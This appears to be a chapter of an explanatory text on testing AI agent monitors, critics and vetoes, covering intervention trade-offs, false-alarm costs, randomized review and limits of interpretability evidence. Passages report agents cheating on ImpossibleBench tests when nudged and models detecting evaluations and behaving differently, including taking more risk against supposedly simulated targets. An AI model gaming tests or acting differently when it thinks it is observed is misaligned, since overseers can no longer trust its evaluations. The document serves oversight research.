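### An accurate critic that lowered success

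A verdict that reliably changes what the agent does may still make the outcome worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts, at each step of an agent's run, whether the run will fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on steps from held-out tasks. When the predicted probability of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

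On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without the critic and 38% with the critic undoing its actions. The agent GLM-4.7 answered 70.3% correctly either way.

To see how this can happen, divide the tasks by what the agent would have done alone. Let p be the share it would have failed. The intervention turns some of those failures into successes, and the share it recovers is r. It also turns some successes into failures, and the share of successes it disrupts is d. So

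change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r > d − p·d. Moving p·d to the left gives p(r + d) > d, so intervening helps when

p > d/(r + d).

The critic's accuracy doesn't appear in the rule. It can only matter through r and d.

Vasudev and colleagues estimated these quantities in a pilot of 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. For the agent Qwen-3-8B, r was about 0.12 and d about 0.56, which gives a threshold of 0.56/0.68 = 0.82. The agent is a poor housekeeper and failed 89% of the tasks, so the rule favours intervening. If the same r and d applied to an agent that failed only 40% of the time, the intervention would be a disaster:

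| | p = 0.89 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gained from recoveries, p·r | 10.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Lost to disruptions, (1 − p)·d | 6.2 points | 33.6 points |
| Change in success rate | +4.5 points | −28.8 points |

In the full run of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised Qwen's success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot had predicted the sign correctly, and it took few resources compared with deploying the critic to find out. But a pilot of 50 tasks is small for estimating d, which has to be estimated from the tasks where the agent succeeds, and an agent with an 11% success rate succeeds on only about five.

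Treating r and d as properties of the intervention is also a problem because an agent that varies from run to run will produce "recoveries" and "disruptions" even without a critic. When Vasudev and colleagues took the better of two completed HotPotQA runs for Qwen, success rose from 57% to 68%, so a second try alone fixed about 11 of every 43 failures. The formula is just arithmetic, so it still gives the correct net change on the tasks that produced r and d, but applying them to a new set of tasks, as in the right-hand column above, is a guess.

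(The published counts need care too. For MiniMax, they list 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions across two benchmarks. That would leave its success almost unchanged, and the same paper reports losses of more than 25 points on both.)

Was the critic's judgment or the interruption to blame? A placebo for the verdict helps here: interrupt just as often, but at random. For Qwen on HotPotQA the results were:

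| When the system intervened | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49% |
| When the critic predicted failure | 51% |
| Only after step 5 | 53% |
| When the critic predicted failure, best threshold | 54% |

Differences of a few points are within the noise for 100 questions, so there is no good evidence that the critic timed its interruptions better than chance. Interruptions did harm regardless of how their timing was chosen. In every case where an intervention lost a correct answer, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. One agent, asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, had the right answer immediately. The critic stopped it, the agent started a search, the critic stopped the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

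Even a perfect critic, one that intervened only in runs that were going to fail, would have added just 4 to 8 points, less than choosing the better of two finished runs.

### Predicting failure and predicting what would help

The critic learned to predict what happens if nobody intervenes, but the decision to intervene depends on how much intervening would change the outcome. Two runs can have the same risk of failure even though a stronger model could still rescue one and nobody could rescue the other.

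In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents to a chosen point in an ALFWorld task, then tried each available action from there: continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%. The two kinds of points were mixed together across the scale, so no threshold on the risk score can separate them. Recalibrating the score without changing the order of the cases doesn't help, because thresholds can still only divide the cases in the same ways. In one test, recalibration cut a confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't change the quality of the decisions.

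Changing what the monitor learns to predict did help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the training label "did the agent fail?" with the value of handing over, while keeping the inputs, model type and decision procedure the same. The average shortfall from the best available action fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

They then used 300 new tasks to test a controller trained on such outcomes, with GPT-5.4 taking over whenever the controller handed off. Compared with a controller that acted on predicted failure, this controller handed off fewer tasks (35% against 48%), and more tasks succeeded (45% against 37%). Handing over every task would have given a 40% success rate. Part of the improvement may come from better decisions about when to quit, which the experiment doesn't separate from better handovers. The gains were small on two benchmarks of reasoning questions, where the only help available was a second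 look by the same model.

### What a false alarm costs

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to monitors for robots. They used two models that turn camera images and instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every few steps during each attempt at a task. They later resumed the attempts from these states, either normally or after a scripted recovery in which the arm freezes, sometimes lets go of the object, and retracts. This produced 128,340 branches.

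Whether an alarm could help depended on the available responses. Of 66 failed attempts by one model, only 14 contained a moment from which continuing would probably have succeeded. Adding the scripted recovery as a second option raised the number to 34.

The other possible response is to stop, reset the scene and start again. The researchers calculated how many false alarms would be acceptable with this response, measuring all losses in resets. In the calculation, p is the share of attempts that fail, a is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and f is the share of successful attempts that set it off.

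1. **Stopping a doomed attempt saves G.** The robot has to reset in any case, so the alarm saves only the time left in the attempt.
2. **Stopping a good attempt costs L.** This is one reset, plus the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the time left in the interrupted attempt.
3. **The two balance when p·a·G = (1 − p)·f·L.** The break-even rate of false alarms is therefore

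f* = [p/(1 − p)] × a·G/L.

The researchers priced time so that a typical successful attempt, 97 steps, cost a tenth of a reset. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the arm has gone too long without moving. On the main test set for the first robot model, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor caught 87.9% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. That leaves 87 steps to save, so G is 0.090. L is 1 + 0.297 − 0.056 = 1.241. The result is

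f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090/1.241 ≈ 1.0%.

The monitor's real false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Using it cost 0.084 resets more per completed task than having no monitor.

Better detection has a limited effect on the tolerable false-alarm rate, f*, because failures here do little harm compared with resets. Even for an ideal detector that catches every failure at step zero (a = 1, G = 0.227), f* is only 2.9%. It ranges from 2.0% to 3.3% across both robot models and different assumptions about when the false alarms occur.

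The main reason not to apply this figure to other systems is that every failure in the experiment was a timeout that broke nothing. If each failure had also done damage worth one reset, and the alarm had prevented it, G would rise to 1.09 and L to about 1.40. The highest acceptable false-alarm rate for the same monitor would then be about 11%, well above its actual rate. For a veto on deletions without a backup, the damage from each failure could be far larger.

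#### Where detection metrics and decisions disagree

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared their monitors on several sets of attempts, giving 15 combinations of monitor and set. They judged each combination on five ordinary measures of how well or how early a monitor detects failure, and 61 of the 75 verdicts were favourable. They also judged whether stopping on the alarm cost less than never stopping, and none of those 15 verdicts was favourable. Because the measures are related and the data overlap, these counts describe the contrast but don't test its statistical significance.

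Part of the explanation is that the detection measures were too easy to satisfy. All 262 failures lasted until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly. Random alarms were also a weak control. Five of the 15 combinations cost less than random alarms at the same rate, but a deliberately reversed monitor also cost less on all four sets where the researchers tried it.

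When alarms triggered the scripted recovery, a gentler response than a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. When the researchers weakened one of the robot models so that it failed more often, one monitor had a lower estimated cost than no monitor in three of six evaluations, as the formula would predict.

### Randomizing review within a run

Restoring a saved state requires a simulator. Without one, a tester can randomise whether the check runs while the agent works. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) describes such a design. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, a coin flip determines whether a reviewer looks at the call first or the call runs directly. One run therefore contains many small experiments, although they all share a single outcome.

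Because an early review changes what happens later, "the effect of review" can mean three different things. Suppose an agent attempts a ruinous deletion, a reviewer always stops it, and a stopped agent tries exactly once more. The effects on the chance that the records survive are:

| Quantity | Comparison | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one review, later reviews random | Review the first attempt or not, then keep flipping the coin | 50 points |
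| Effect of one review, no later reviews | Review the first attempt or not, then never review again | 0 points |
| Policy gain | Review every deletion, or review nothing | 100 points |

All three are correct answers, and a company that asked the second question would conclude that review is useless.

The design rests on four assumptions:

- The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the reviews the agent actually received.
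- Given the history so far, each assignment is independent of what would happen later. The coin guarantees this.
- Every choice that the comparison requires has some chance of occurring.
- One run doesn't affect another. This could fail if several agents share a live database.

The first quantity needs nothing more. The other two are harder to estimate because few runs follow the required pattern of reviews. With ten calls left, for example, only one run in 1,024 will have no further reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit a model of how the effect of a review varies with the history, and their intervals for these two quantities are valid only if that model is correct.

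The researchers tested the design on three benchmarks. In one, τ-bench Retail, an agent handles customers' orders and GPT-6 Luna reviews its tool calls. When the agent was based on GPT-5 nano, review raised the chance of completing the task, whether the call looked something up or changed something. When it was based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had an average effect close to zero, though reviewing look-ups of account details did help. The researchers also checked the modelled policy gains directly by running nine review policies for 456 episodes each. All nine policies helped according to both the model and the direct runs, and eight of the nine direct estimates fell inside the model's intervals. This supports the modelled gains on τ-bench Retail, but the other two benchmarks had no such check.

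In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to time and calculation tools raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points out of 100 (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls to the tool that builds a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). The researchers examined 49 groups of calls without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the timestamp result is a reason to run a new trial of that tool, but not yet to deploy the review.

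The third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, is used for the reverse purpose, to test whether a note can make the agent behave worse. The agent must write code that passes a set of tests without editing them, but some of the tests contradict each other. After a failed submission, a coin flip determines whether the agent gets a neutral note or a hostile one that encourages cheating. The hostile note raised the rate of violations by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) when one attempt remained and by 3.3 points (0.6 to 6.1) after the first failure. It had almost no effect when fewer than half of the tests passed. The agent seems easiest to corrupt when it is nearly finished or nearly out of attempts, though the intervals for the 9.4-point and 3.3-point increases overlap.

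These experiments required many runs. The retail benchmark took 2,280 runs for each agent and ToolSandbox took 3,096. ImpossibleBench took 1,236 in total, and the researchers analysed the 1,218 that had a recorded outcome.

### Helping without tracking, and tracking without helping

None of these results shows what a verdict depends on. Forcing or randomising a verdict overrides whatever would normally determine it, so the experiment measures the consequences of a block but not whether the veto would have blocked for the right reason. In the retail benchmark, the reviewer could replace a proposed call with a better one, so a more capable model that rewrote calls without noticing which were wrong might also have raised the success rate.

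A check can help without tracking anything. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues included a clock that stopped every attempt at a fixed step, using no information about the robot. On one of their four sets of attempts, the clock did better than never stopping. No real monitor did so on any of the four. Similarly, the veto that fires on the word "production" would have prevented most of the bad deletions in the log.

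A veto can also track what it monitors perfectly and still make the outcome worse. Suppose a veto always detects correctly whether a backup exists, and blocks all 200 deletions that lack one. Five of those deletions would have destroyed records that take 20 hours each to rebuild, so blocking them saves 100 hours. The other 195 would have removed only junk, and each needless block wastes an hour of an engineer's time. The veto passes every test of whether it tracks the backup, but the company loses 95 more hours with it than without it.

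## What interventions cannot establish about a learned system

Suppose the backup veto has passed every test. It blocks when an engineer removes the backup and stops blocking when the backup returns, placebo changes don't affect its verdict, and patching one direction in its activations switches the verdict. These results show how the veto behaved under those edits. Even if every measurement was correct, they don't establish that the veto normally uses that direction or that it will behave the same way on live tasks next year.

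### Activations the model never produces

An edited storage listing is usually one that could exist, but an edit to a model's activations may produce a combination of numbers that no input would cause. The model's response to that combination may reveal little about how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show why it is hard to keep patched activations within the natural range. Suppose the natural activations consist of two numbers and fill a disc of radius 1. Patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. With enough patches, some activations will fall outside any natural shape except a box whose sides line up with the patched numbers. They also found that three common methods, including the difference of means, produced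 activations in language models that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differ from each other.

Such a departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. A small worked example in the paper shows how it can do harm. A network has three hidden units and answers "A" if any of them is active, and "B" otherwise. Some class A inputs activate the first unit and the rest activate the second, while no natural input activates the third. One layer earlier, the researchers added the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs. The answer changed to "A" both times, as one would expect if the difference captured what the network uses to recognise class A. But for one of the inputs, the change came entirely through the third unit, which plays no part in recognising real class A inputs. (Averages are also suspect here. The mean of the two natural class A states activates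 no unit at all, so the network would label it "B".)

An edit's side effects may appear only in some contexts. When the network was extended with a third possible answer, "C", the same edit produced "A" or "C" depending on the strength of a second signal. At a strength of 0.8, the edited network produced "C", although the unedited one would not have.

A tester can measure how far edited activations lie from natural ones, check whether the edit activates units that are inactive on real inputs, and repeat the edit in many contexts. Grant and colleagues trained a patching method with a penalty for activations outside the natural range. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. They caution that this reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of hidden pathways.

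### Parts that compensate for a removed one

If a veto still blocks after a developer removes a direction thought to represent the monitored state, the veto may still be using that state. Even if the direction was the correct one, other parts of the network may have compensated for its removal.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) also found compensation when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The compensation was incomplete, varied a great deal between prompts, and sometimes overshot. These findings suggested that some parts of a network react when another part fails.

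A newer account is that the compensating parts were active all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had four language models judge whether factual statements were true or false. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's values with those from a matched statement of the opposite kind removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. Other directions, which they call counterweights, pushed against the core even in the unedited model. When the researchers weakened the core's signal, the counterweights' opposition weakened too.

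They describe the contribution of a later direction as

contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core and λ is the strength of the core's signal. λ is 1 in the unedited run, −1 when the core has the value from the matched statement, and 0 halfway between. A counterweight has a negative γ. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of the direction's range.

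A counterweight can make a removal test understate what the core contributes. Suppose the core adds 10λ to the veto's preference for "block" and the counterweight adds −6λ, with λ equal to 1 in the unedited run. Setting λ to 0 lowers the preference from 4 to 0, a drop of only 4, although the core was contributing 10. If the counterweight added −10λ instead, removing the signal would change nothing. The net effect would be zero, but the core would still be contributing 10, and further training that altered only the counterweight could make the core matter a great deal.

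The same scale shows that "removing" a signal can mean something quite different. Take the earlier example of a direction along which the activation is 5 with a backup and 9 without one. The neutral value is 7, but projecting the direction out sets it to 0. In a run without a backup, this gives

λ = 2 × (7 − 0) / (5 − 9) = −3.5.

The edit replaces the signal that a backup is missing with an exaggerated signal that a backup exists. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the usual ways of removing a component all have this problem, because the data, rather than the experimenter, determines the strength of the edit.

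The evidence comes from one kind of question, with the answer read at a single token, and from directions chosen because they affect words related to truth. The linear relationship also holds only within the natural range. The same pattern appeared in seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an older model in which researchers had already seen compensation, but it is too early to say that all compensation works this way.

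A tester can vary the signal in steps across its natural range instead of deleting it. Removing suspected parts together also helps, because if two routes carry the backup's status to the verdict, cutting only one may change nothing. Similarly, a veto and a database's own check can each look unnecessary while the other is on.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even a clear positive result may fit more than one account of how the network works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

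The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give all the right answers by themselves, and then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the opposite order, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under patching. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

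The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Median number found | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect matches to an algorithm | 8 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. The last layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits. These networks are all tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, but they argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

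Many questions about a safety check can be answered without choosing among the 45,543 interpretations. The output depends on both inputs under all of them, and an engineer can establish that a veto depends on the backup without knowing which neurons are involved. The choice matters when someone wants to use the mechanism, for instance by placing a probe where the veto supposedly stores the backup's status. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. The engineer should look for an edit for which the surviving explanations predict different results, and run it. If there is no such edit, the engineer can still report what the explanations have in common.

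### Matching any network to any algorithm

Single neurons seldom correspond to single variables, so researchers usually convert the activations into new coordinates with a reversible *map* before patching. They replace one or a few coordinates with values from another run, convert back, and check whether the network gives the answer the hypothesised algorithm would give. The share of these edits that produce the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

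Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, this test can match any network to any algorithm. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs leave different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
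- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network already gives the right answers for the task.

In outline, a map can exploit these assumptions as follows:

1. **Give each input its own pair of codes.** One code stands for the algorithm's variable, such as whether a backup exists, and the other for everything else. No two inputs share a code, which is possible because their activations differ.
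2. **Recognise patched pairs.** Patching joins the first code from one run to the second code from another. No single input produces that pair, so the map is free to send it to any unused activation.
3. **Supply the answer.** The map sends the pair to an activation that makes the network output what the algorithm would. The third assumption guarantees that one exists.
4. **Leave ordinary runs alone.** An unpatched pair leads back to the original activation, and the network gives its usual correct answer.

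The map is in effect a lookup table. It passes the test perfectly, but the person who built the map supplied the answers.

Flexible maps can also learn to do this in practice. In one task, a model had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Sutter and colleagues took language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and trained a non-linear map for each, reaching 100% accuracy. They also followed a model with 410 million parameters through its training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

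This result has led to a dispute about whether researchers can learn anything about a network from the method. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) replies that even a contrived map gives real control over the network on the inputs it covers, so the match is genuine if that control is all anyone wants. But people nearly always want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and for this the map has to fit the way the network itself encodes information. One way to aim for this is to use only linear maps, which cannot encode an arbitrary lookup table. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

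Sutter and colleagues' own experiments partly support the reply. A flexible map failed when they tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Testing on new material can therefore reveal some maps that are lookup tables, though the flexible maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. Limiting the maps also has a drawback, since a linear map will miss anything the network encodes non-linearly.

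### When a linear map links unrelated directions

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a false match that needs only a direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. The match is false because a linear map can connect these two directions even if the network never does.

The earlier veto with the two-number activation h = (n, w) shows how. The veto ignores n, which marks a missing backup. Suppose it blocks whenever w, which marks the word "production", is above 0.4. An engineer patches along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), copying from a run without a backup, (1, 0), into a run with one, (0, 0). The runs differ by (1, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5). Adding it to (0, 0) gives a patched activation of (0.5, 0.5), so w is above 0.4 and the veto blocks.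 The engineer's choice of direction turned a difference in n into a change in w, which makes the veto look as though it responded to the missing backup.

Editing the listing would expose the mistake, because the edit changes n but not w, so the verdict stays the same. Tests inside a model should therefore supplement tests on its inputs, not replace them.

To show that this happens in real models, the researchers hypothesised that Pythia-1B, a small language model, uses singular verbs after masculine subjects and plural verbs after feminine ones, a rule that no competent model of English follows. They trained a slightly extended rotation to find this rule. Patching with the resulting map strongly shifted the model's choice between singular and plural verbs.

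A second, more plausible case involved carrying in addition. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens, and a network might have a variable for that carry. The researchers found a two-dimensional subspace in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to hold it, since patching there changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed the subspace, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Nearly half of all pairs of final digits require a carry, so removing the real variable should have lowered accuracy far more. The researchers acknowledge that the rest of the model might compensate for some of the loss. The model may also represent the carry elsewhere.

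The paper also includes a geometric check, in which the tester moves the activation to many points in the subspace and records the output at each. If the feature is real, activations from natural inputs should already lie in the region that produces their output. In the two false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output, but for subject-verb agreement the two directions lined up.

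### Situations the test did not include

Twenty yes-or-no features of a deletion task, such as whether the backup is encrypted, can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so a thousand runs cover fewer than 0.1% of them. The feature "backup exists" may also be too coarse. Showing that a veto responds to whether a backup is complete or missing doesn't establish what it does when the backup is half-written, a month old or stored under a former name.

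Random sampling supports claims about tasks from the same source, but not about new kinds of task. The maps that failed on new names had looked excellent on test sentences with familiar names. To find such failures, an engineer can hold back whole kinds of task, such as every task on one storage system, and test the veto on them only at the end. The engineer should also state which kinds of task the result covers, so that the company can send the others to a person.

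### Tests the model can recognise

A model may respond directly to signs that it is being tested. Suppose a veto inspects storage when an episode looks like a test, perhaps because the databases are small and have invented names, and otherwise fires on the word "production". Removing the backup then raises its block rate by 96 points in the sandbox but has no effect on a live system. More sandbox runs can't reveal this because they all look like tests, just as a log can't separate the effects of a cue and the state if the two always coincide. Training on two kinds of data could produce this split without any deception by the veto.

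Current models consider whether they are in a test. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked, but it also suspected a test more often than the others, so its record is weaker evidence about live systems than it seems. Tests can also overstate a model's risk-taking, since a model may take more risks when it believes its target is simulated, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

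A tester can vary whether an episode looks like a test independently of the monitored state. For the veto, this means removing and restoring the backup both in episodes that look like tests and in episodes that look live. Anthropic's experiment with certificate details varied the appearance in this way. Both conditions were needed to find that the change affected what Mythos 5 wrote about its target but not how often it went ahead.

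Devbunova's results show that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test may instead be responding to the format of the prompt. The model's written reasoning is not conclusive either, because signs of a test can affect its behavior without appearing in that reasoning.

An engineer can run a better test on a veto that only reads text. The engineer copies real deletion requests as they arrive, edits the line about the backup in the copies, and sends the original and edited versions to a second instance of the veto whose verdicts aren't acted on. Apart from the edited line, the input comes from live requests. This doesn't work for an agent, because its later inputs depend on its actions.

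### Results that expire after retraining

The results of a causal test hold only for the weights that were tested. Retraining a safety check replaces the equation for its verdict in the structural causal model, so earlier measurements of that equation no longer apply.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's safety testing, Anthropic reported that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. A feature here is a pattern in the activations that seems to represent something. Anthropic therefore found it difficult to explain a change in behaviour just by how much more or less active a feature had become.

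Suppose a feature for "no backup" has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation adds 3 to the veto's preference for "block", for a total of 6. If retraining leaves the activation at 2 but cuts the effect of each unit to zero, the feature no longer contributes to the verdict, but a probe that reads the activation will be just as accurate as before.

The removal tests on Mistral-7B are a similar reason for caution, because their result differed between checkpoints. Replacing a model can even reverse an effect, as it did for the hint that Shao and colleagues tested.

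Which tests to repeat depends on which part of the causal chain has changed:

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The veto's weights | Edits to the backup's status in both directions, cue edits and placebo changes. Then fit new probes and directions, and repeat removal and patching. |
| The veto's prompt or written policy | The same edits to the input, with reruns of unedited inputs |
| The agent's model | Forced verdicts and counts of attempted violations, plus a search for new cues, since the new agent may word its instructions differently |
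| The storage system or backup job | Removing and restoring the real backup in a sandbox |
| Other checks or tools around the veto | Forced verdicts, with the other checks switched on and off |

After retraining, the developer should find each direction again before testing it. Removing the old direction may have no effect even if the veto still depends on the backup's status, because retraining may have changed the direction that represents that status.

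Repeating every test after each update takes a lot of work, but a small check can catch the worst failures. An engineer could draw ten different tasks at random and remove the backup in five of them. A veto that still inspects storage, with its 2% error rate, will block exactly those five about 82% of the time. A veto that now fires on the word "production" will do so about once in 10,000 checks. After any other result, the engineer should run the full set of tests. Ten runs will usually miss a smaller decline, such as a fall from 98% to 90% in how often the veto blocks tasks without a backup, so the full tests still need a regular schedule.
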